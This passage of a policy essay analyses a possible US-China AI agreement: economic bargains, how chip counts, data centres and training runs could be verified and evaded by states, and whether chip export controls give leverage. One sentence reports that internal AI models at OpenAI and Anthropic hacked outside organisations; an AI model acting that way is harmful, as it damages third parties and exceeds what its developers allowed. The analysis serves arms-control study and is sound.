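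The council could add members with important technology or economic power, and give other states a vote on some rules. But more vetoes would slow its response to new dangers. It might be better to let the two powers act quickly in an emergency but require broader approval for permanent changes.

Other states would also want economic benefits. In the example, the United States and China have 19.8 to gain from agreeing. If they spent 10 of it on compensating other states, they would still have 9.8 to share. If the American government doubted the danger and the gain was only 6.7, the same payment would exceed the gain and make the agreement worse than racing.

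Offering other countries access to AI services would cost less than offering them money, but some would still want their own chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club restricting access to chips could be difficult or impossible to build if ordinary economic activity needs the same chips as advanced AI. Supervised data centres could help by letting other countries use powerful hardware without giving them unrestricted control of it. Those countries would still depend on the club's goodwill, so a guarantee of continued access could matter to them as much as the amount of computing power.

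## How each side could check the other

None of these bargains would last if one side could cheat without the other noticing. A denial policy needs fairly little checking, because the United States has to find out where its exports end up but doesn't have to show China anything about its own data centres. Under a reciprocal limit, Chinese inspectors would need to know what millions of American chips were doing, and American inspectors would need to know about chips that Huawei made and sold inside China.

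A state that cheated would also be far more capable than a smuggler. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want checks strong enough to make a forbidden training run take, for example, a hundred times as long.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, both of which start with counting the chips. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

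### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it through packaging to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations within a year. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and ask to see chips chosen at random, and cameras would watch the sites between visits.

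Inspectors can detect a large diversion of chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a government declares a million chips and secretly moves 3,800 of them, the number needed after four years in the earlier example. Inspectors who ask to see about 790 randomly chosen chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if eight chips were enough for a dangerous training run, inspectors would have to check about 310,000 for the same chance of detecting the diversion.

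Chips sold before the registry began are harder to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal where a chip is. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Chips could also report their location by answering coded messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

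The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think that chips able to resist a determined state are at least two years away. A faster option might be to seal each existing chip in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

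### Locating the large sites

Outsiders can already find many large data centres without permission. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that researchers measure the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use, then compare the estimate with permits and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the researchers miss some smaller sites and often cannot tell who is using the computers.

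When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified sites holding only 15% of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would need governments to declare the rest. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would move the vast majority of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate is probably too low, but inspections may still be feasible, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

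### Confirming what the chips are doing

The simplest check is to confirm that a chip is switched off. But both countries would want to keep running AI models for users, so inspectors would have to distinguish that permitted work from forbidden training in the same building.

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions exchange much less. One method, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, uses this difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

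Another method is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that computes a hash of this traffic, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it by repeating the work. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was. The device cannot stop forbidden training inside the data centre, but it makes the resulting model harder to get out.

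Inspectors could also add up the computation used in all the declared work and compare it with the most the chips could have done in that time. If the difference is small, the chips could not also have carried out a large hidden run.

Electrical measurements can help too. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson attached a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. The detector caught nearly all the hidden AI training, including training that Kimpson had disguised, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work. That is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine the signals before deciding what to investigate.

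The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts its operations.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Available now | Intrusive |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) | Developers are learning to train models over slow connections |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | A small team could build a demonstration device in a few months (Cankaya and colleagues) | Needs a secure facility that can repeat the work exactly |
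| Power sensors | Tested on one chip with a small model (Kimpson) | An operator could corrupt the recordings of permitted work |
| Meters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely (Ansari) | Old chips do not have them |

If development began at the end of 2026, meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. In the earlier example, a joint regime would stop being sufficient between 2034 and 2038, so the meters might become widespread just before then. Devices that inspectors can add to existing chips matter more because they could be ready by 2029.

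These dates are rough guesses that assume someone pays for the work. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

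### Looking for hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding data centres to be the first step to fail as a dangerous training run comes to need fewer chips. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

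The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But a state that tried hard to conceal a site might be able to hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but a limit of 10^24 would depend almost entirely on keeping track of chips. In 120 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 4×10^25 operations, which is only 4% of the 10^27 FLOP run in the earlier example but 40 times the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Even the higher limit would not be easy to enforce for long. If the computation required halves every eight months, a run that takes 10^27 FLOP today would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about three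 years.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because several small sites could train a model together. They think searching for secret data centres might work if a violation required more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it.

People may notice violations that satellites miss, and governments could start rewarding whistleblowers and interviewing staff almost immediately. Scher suggests a reward programme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to an informant's family might also help. But Baker and colleagues point out that success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were.

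Inspectors could also demand to see suspicious buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one.

A ban on AI research would be even harder to check, because many useful experiments need only a handful of chips. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. These measures could constrain known companies but would do little to find a small secret team.

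### What inspections give away

A state may refuse inspections even if it does not plan to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a state will comply if

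[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of being caught if it does not. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful cheating compared with having no deal, and k is the cost of trying. A state that cheats successfully also loses S, because its new weapons become known and the deal ends.

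Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. Inspections then need at least a 37.5% chance of catching the cheat. If the deal is worth only 6, they need about a 79% chance. A deal that is worth less therefore needs more intrusive inspections, which are more likely to give the inspecting side a military advantage.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and the superpowers agreed to inspections only when they thought the risk to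 their secrets was fairly small.

A rival can already find and count most large data centres, but what happens inside them is much more sensitive. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models, what its customers ask or what the armed forces are doing with AI. A spy who copied a model's weights could take the result of the whole project.

Several of the proposed methods would reveal less:

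- With network fingerprints, the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device so that the two sides do not have to trust the same processor.
- An AI system could review a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules. Scher warns that inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had tricked the reviewer.
- A power sensor measures electricity without reading the model or its data.
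- For devices that both sides must trust, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two security processors, one made by each side. The device would lock if they disagreed.

The verification methods that reveal least about the inspected state mostly still need development. Inspectors, cameras and interviews are available now but reveal much more. The first agreement that both sides could safely verify might therefore cover only the largest sites and the number of chips they hold. Both sides would more easily accept limits on how those chips are used once the less intrusive methods worked.

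### How chip controls affect the count

Restricting chip exports can make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart note that if fewer countries have large numbers of AI chips, fewer governments need to take part. Controls on chipmaking machines also help by limiting how many factories inspectors would have to watch.

American efforts to stop chip smuggling could also produce tools for checking compliance. The Chip Security Act, still a bill in November 2026, would require companies to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,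 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A system that catches smugglers may not work against a government with its own chip laboratories. It would also report only on exported chips, but China would want similar information about chips in the United States. Still, engineers would learn where the technology fails from experience with millions of chips.

Smuggling makes the chips in China harder to count. Owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to declare them if that meant punishment or confiscation, so an agreement might need an amnesty. Even if Beijing ordered everyone to declare their chips, American inspectors would have no reliable sales records to compare with the declarations.

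China's own chip industry creates a bigger long-term problem. A tracking system in Nvidia's chips cannot locate Huawei's, and TSMC's records do not show what Chinese factories produce. Inspectors would need access to those factories, which Beijing may consider as sensitive as its data centres. They would also have to adjust for the weaker performance of Huawei's chips.

China makes so little AI computing power that an error in counting its chips would hardly affect a race at the frontier. But the same error could easily conceal the 3,800 chips in the example. Controls on finished chips may worsen this problem if they push Chinese companies towards smugglers and domestic suppliers.

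### Whether an agreement is impossible to verify

McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department, writes that any AI agreement with China now "would be impossible to verify". He mostly argues that China has a poor record on arms control and would not negotiate in good faith, and he does not explain which technical step of verification would fail.

His claim is too strong as a statement about technology. If both governments admitted inspectors, they could count the chips at large declared sites and confirm that some were switched off. They could also detect many undeclared sites big enough for the largest training runs. Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

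McGuire's argument is stronger when applied to stricter agreements. Nobody can yet reliably verify a worldwide cap of 10^24 FLOP or a ban on small research experiments. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments strongly want an agreement and will give inspectors access, which McGuire doubts. Their study therefore cannot show that China would let inspectors into Huawei's factories, or that the United States would let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI's data centres.

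McGuire himself expects verification to become possible. He argues that China would be more likely to comply if the United States had a much larger lead, because it would fear that superior American models would detect any violation. Those models might help analysts search satellite images and trade records, but they would not help China check the United States. A reciprocal agreement would still need inspectors and devices that both sides trusted.

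## Whether chip controls give leverage for an agreement

McGuire wants an eventual AI agreement with China to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but he opposes negotiating limits while China is close behind.

### The case for widening the gap first

McGuire argues that Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. He estimates that China is about eight months behind and says its leaders believe they can close the gap. Meaningful limits on AI development would make it harder to catch up, so he expects Beijing to refuse them and to use safety talks to ask for technology.

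McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it then keeps its promises. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls, which he thinks would widen America's lead to 18 or 24 months. He prefers this last option. If Chinese leaders were that far behind and saw American models as a serious threat, he expects they would want a deal even if it put only modest limits on American AI.

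Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence would be militarily decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If two closely matched governments believed this, neither could rely on a treaty, because the first to cheat might win for good. The arms treaties of the 1980s were more stable because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a few extra warheads built in secret would have made little difference.

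Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to get about two years ahead. Once they were clearly going to win, they would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. He expects the United States to make this offer to avoid a last-minute attack, and he expects China to accept because it would have no better option.

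A lead could also be useful without an agreement. Aschenbrenner suggests that the leader could use part of its lead to pause for six months at a critical moment, or to devote much of its computing power to alignment. He thinks nobody would dare to do this with a lead of only two months.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to this argument, if recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need a limit on its pace, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, argues that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape its rules.

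Withholding something gives a government leverage under three conditions:

1. The rival values it.
2. The government is willing to give it up in return for what it wants.
3. The exchange happens before it loses its value.

In negotiating an agreement, the United States could offer China access to chips, or it could offer to restrain its own AI developers. McGuire would offer only the second. He wants any AI dialogue to exclude export controls, so in his plan the controls widen the gap between American and Chinese AI but are not part of a deal.

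### Whether China wants what the United States withholds

Chinese companies clearly want American chips. Of 103 models that Chinese developers created in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that the companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. They have also found ways around the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

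People close to the Chinese government complain about the controls too. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs the AI Policy Network, met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing in 2026. He writes in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that they raised export controls first, then limits on remote access to computing power, then American blacklists of Chinese companies, before asking to talk about managing risk.

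Yet the Chinese government has turned American chips away. Washington cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that very few had arrived by July 2026 and that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, reports that Beijing told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Beijing reportedly also told AI laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering allowing H200s for advanced research.

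Beijing seems to value American chips but distrust the supply. MacCarthy (2026) says in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* that Chinese officials see the chips as a weakness Washington could exploit at any time, and would rather put up with worse chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. But The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) goes too far in claiming that China "doesn't even want them", since Beijing has considered setting some aside for its best researchers.

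Beijing might value chipmaking machines and foreign memory more than rented computing power, but Washington can cut off rentals if a deal collapses, while a machine would keep working. Until November 2026, Washington could offer little by allowing rentals, because they were already legal. Under the new rule, it can offer access to large foreign clusters as part of a deal.

It is less clear how much China values American restraint. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer attributes the reaction partly to Chinese fears of American containment. He thinks China's position could change as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. McGuire thinks Beijing will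 care about American restraint only once it is much further behind, but if Singer is right, evidence of danger could change its position without a larger gap.

A larger gap could even make Chinese leaders less willing to sign. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When Beall mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Leaders who believe this would be especially wary of making concessions from a position of weakness, which maximum pressure is meant to create.

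### Whether the United States would make the trade

No US administration has publicly offered to lift the chip controls in return for limits on AI. Jake Sullivan, who helped design them, told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation".

The Trump administration does negotiate over the controls, but for things other than an AI agreement. According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), in August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after first demanding 20%. The money came from American companies, and China made no promise about AI in return.

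China also has leverage over the United States. The administration presented renewed sales of the H20 as a bargaining chip, but Rhodium Group saw them partly as an admission that Chinese pressure, including over critical raw materials, was working. The exchange over the Affiliates Rule and rare earths followed later that year. If Washington keeps relaxing controls to protect its supply of minerals, it will have less to offer in return for limits on AI.

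The advocates of pressure do not want to trade away the controls either. Beall would tighten them while the two governments coordinated on a narrow set of shared dangers. If Washington took this advice, China could not get the controls lifted by accepting limits on AI. The plan would then depend on whether the United States would limit its own AI while it was far ahead.

The payoff example suggests that the United States would demand more as its lead grew. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is consistent with this. He offers China noninterference and a share of the benefits but does not mention a ceiling on American development, although the safety rules might constrain American laboratories. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that, on his account, could destroy China's nuclear forces.

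Aschenbrenner cites nuclear nonproliferation as proof that a leader can offer benefits and enforce a regime from a position of strength. The United States dealt with many non-nuclear states in roughly this way. But the Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty as it approached parity with the United States, and it kept its own weapons.

American officials have shown little interest in using their present lead for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A longer lead would weaken that argument, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the eight-month lead McGuire describes has not been enough to change Bessent's mind.

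The US government will restrain American companies when it sees an immediate danger. The Center for American Progress reports that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training better ones.

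Anthropic has begun to slow down a little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

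By McGuire's estimate, six weeks is about a sixth of the American lead. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, and they could overtake it long before China caught up. A national lead gives companies time for safety work only if they all slow down together, which probably requires the government to make them. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author, says Trump has indicated that he is not interested in doing that.

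In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) instead propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual slowdown. They think China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A mutual slowdown would not do that, so China would have more reason to agree to it than to Aschenbrenner's plan.

Threatening to cut off a country's chip supply works only if the country is still being supplied. Partly for this reason, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others argue for selling chips to China, hoping that China's dependence on them will give Washington leverage later. Nvidia would profit from those sales. Beijing also understands the risk of dependence, which helps explain why it blocked Nvidia's H200 chips.

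The November rule could have been such a threat. Washington instead issued it in the same week Trump visited China, as Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported. Washington could still offer to relax the rule, since existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence.

### Whether the leverage would last

The controls will gradually lose their value if they speed up Chinese chipmaking. MacCarthy argues that their only effect is to help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency. An article in Just Security makes the more limited claim that banning even the weaker chips designed to comply with American rules may encourage China to manufacture chips independently.

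Bresnick replies that the drive is more than a decade old and that Beijing would keep subsidising its industry either way, because a temporary relaxation doesn't remove the risk that Washington will cut China off later. Events in 2026 support this. Beijing promoted Chinese chips and blocked the H200s even after Washington decided to allow their sale.

But China did this after more than three years of controls, so it does not show what would have happened without them. The controls probably gave Huawei customers that subsidies alone had not brought in, since even the Chinese military used to prefer American chips. So far, though, the limits on machines and memory seem to have held Huawei back more than the extra customers have helped it.

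Lifting the controls now would not restore the pre-2022 situation. Beijing has learned how vulnerable it was and would probably keep supporting Huawei, while better machines and more memory would help Huawei produce more chips. A general relaxation could therefore reduce US leverage without making China dependent again.

The H200 may not be a useful offer for long. Huawei plans to have a chip of similar performance in the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, though it may struggle to make enough. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to the quality of China's own, to preserve a fixed American advantage in computing power. Washington would then always have a slightly better chip to offer, but it would have to keep selling China better chips.

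Rhodium Group estimated how the American advantage in computing power would change under two policies. Under the transactional policy, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent computing power through the big American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, it enforces controls on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

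| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group estimates that the 2027 gap in that second comparison would be sixfold without strict enforcement. These ratios convert roughly into months if we assume that a sixfold advantage corresponds to McGuire's eight-month lead and that training compute doubles every six months. Strict enforcement would double the advantage in 2027, adding six months and giving the United States a lead of about 14 months. By 2030 the lead would be about 17 months if Chinese production grew slowly, but only six or seven if it grew fast.

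This calculation ignores distillation and differences in algorithms, so it cannot rule out McGuire's 18 to 24 months. But it suggests that tighter controls would reach the low end of his range only around 2030, and only if Huawei did poorly for a few years. If Huawei did well, the United States would have its best chance to bargain around 2027 and would lose leverage by waiting.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chips are no longer a reliable choke point. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers such as DeepSeek compensate for scarce hardware with better algorithms. Countries also compete over how quickly people and businesses adopt AI, which often doesn't require the largest models. Chatham House would add other controls, such as limits on training compute and on the queries people can run, and identity checks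 for cloud customers.

These arguments show that controls will not stop China from developing advanced AI. They are less convincing against using the controls as leverage, because China might still make concessions to remove an obstacle that it can get around only slowly and expensively. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Its point about algorithms applies mainly to reaching a fixed level of capability, since a shortage of chips can still hold China back at the frontier.

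The inconsistency in American policy that Chatham House criticizes is a bigger problem for bargaining. Trump allowed H200 sales without asking for limits on AI in return, while Congress was trying to tighten the controls. China therefore has reason to wait for another unconditional concession, and to doubt that one it negotiated would survive the next change of policy.

### How much time there is

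Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that the right policy depends on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time, a question that Sullivan and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. If superintelligence were a few years away and needed the best American chips, delaying China could give the United States a permanent advantage. If not, strict controls would mostly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and help their Chinese competitors.

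Events since Brookings published this in February have contradicted its judgement that progress had levelled off and that leading models were becoming interchangeable. In April, Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos, which could find unpatched flaws in every major operating system, according to Beall. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. By September, Amodei was describing progress since about the summer as drastically fast. Rhodium Group wrote in December that AI could not yet build its successors without human help, but might be nearing that point.

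By Brookings' own reasoning, the case for strict controls is now stronger. But faster progress does not prove that superintelligence is close, and some of Brookings' other objections remain. Chinese companies have built capable models despite the controls, including Zhipu's GLM-5, which Brookings says relied entirely on Chinese chips. MacCarthy's argument about self-sufficiency does not depend on slow progress either.

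Fast progress also creates a problem for the plan to widen the gap first. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, chips and American restraint will be extremely valuable, but Washington may have to bargain with roughly the lead it has now rather than the longer one McGuire and Aschenbrenner want. If superintelligence is 15 years away, the United States has plenty of time to build a lead, but China also has time to build its own chip industry. Waiting is most attractive if superintelligence arrives around 2030 and Chinese chipmaking has gone badly until then.

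## Whether chip controls make an agreement harder to reach

Chip controls give the United States something to offer in negotiations, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate. Critics worry that Chinese leaders may see American AI safety proposals as another attempt to hold China back, and that meetings about AI may turn into arguments about chips. They also worry that China may answer each new restriction with one of its own, and that Beijing may not believe an American promise to lift the controls.

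American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI since May 2024, with chip controls in force throughout. These talks offer some evidence of which worries are justified.

### Safety or containment

China's official position links AI safety to access to technology. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip rules. It calls on governments to cooperate against AI risks, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative does not name the United States, but the description fits the chip controls. On this view, an agreement on AI that left the controls in place would be incomplete.

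A government that thinks this way will easily distrust American warnings. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, Chinese officials first treated the model's hacking abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access, Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They later began to worry that American companies would develop such tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Lee thinks this worry gave Beijing a real reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication.

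That change took only weeks, during which Washington did not lift the chip controls. Chinese officials can evidently resent the controls and still take a danger seriously once they see it.

The controls also create practical obstacles. Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which complicates their attendance at international conferences, according to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review by the technology analyst Paul Triolo. Chinese academics attended a 2025 meeting in Singapore where researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety, but no leading Chinese AI company did.

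### How far the critics go

Sebastian Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2023. He told The Wire China in May 2026 that he had changed his mind after an eight-day book tour of China that year. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference to AI safety, but in about 30 conversations, people kept raising the subject before he did. He admits that this was a small sample, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party mostly wants to go faster. His hosts also took him to meet researchers and technology companies, not the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

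Mallaby calls the controls "an act of aggression", but he would keep them for now while opening talks with China. If a nonproliferation agreement came within reach, he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener". This puts him closer to people who want to use the controls as leverage than his language suggests. Under the agreement he proposes, both governments would review models before release, much as American regulators review medicines, and would bar developers from publishing the weights. He is not sure that China would accept.

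Triolo goes further, arguing that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so, because no rules can work worldwide without China. He also fears a misjudgement. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan in a way it would not otherwise have considered. He recommends a channel for the two governments to discuss AGI, and lighter controls on some technologies, such as inference chips, to build confidence.

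Washington has since done something close to both. It allowed H20 sales again in 2025 and H200 sales in January 2026, and in May the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Triolo's prediction that the policy would rule out progress was therefore too strong. But the chip sales may have contributed little to the dialogue, because Beijing blocked most of the H200s and Lee attributes the momentum before the May meeting partly to Mythos.

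Like Triolo, MacCarthy has a low opinion of the controls, but he expects them to damage diplomacy less. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, an accusation that Beijing calls groundless. MacCarthy predicted on 13 November that the scandal would lead to tighter controls but not end the safety dialogue. As evidence of Chinese interest, he pointed to a new report on frontier AI from a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator, which assesses the risks much as Western researchers do. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke thought the scandal had ended already faint hopes for cooperation on AI safety.

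### Minerals as retaliation

China's most effective reply to the chip controls has been to withhold minerals. In December 2024, one day after BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into products such as chips, infrared lenses and ammunition. It imposed controls on rare earths in 2025, partly in response to American tariffs. In mid-2025 Triolo expected the costs to mount, first as electric-car makers and other companies halted production, and later as Western countries had to rebuild whole supply chains.

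Trump and Xi called a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind it, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. The two sides have had trouble keeping to the bargain, and because it is unwritten, each can easily accuse the other of breaking it. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. When Washington restricted rented computing power in November 2026, China's foreign ministry said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides".

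In DigiChina's forum, Triolo warns of a cycle in which each control prompts retaliation that does wider damage. The cycle also leads Washington to secure minerals with concessions it could have traded for limits on AI.

China could also retaliate by ending the AI talks. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but it has not publicly cancelled an AI meeting over a chip rule.

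### Promises that might not last

An offer to lift the controls is worth less to China if Beijing doubts that Washington will keep its word. In the earlier example of a race to AGI, an equal split of the gains from an agreement gave China 39.5, compared with 29.6 from racing. Suppose that 15 of the 39.5 came from promised access to American chips. If Beijing thought it had a 30% chance of getting them, the agreement would be worth 29.0 and China would do better to race. Signing would make sense only if Beijing put the chance at 34% or more.

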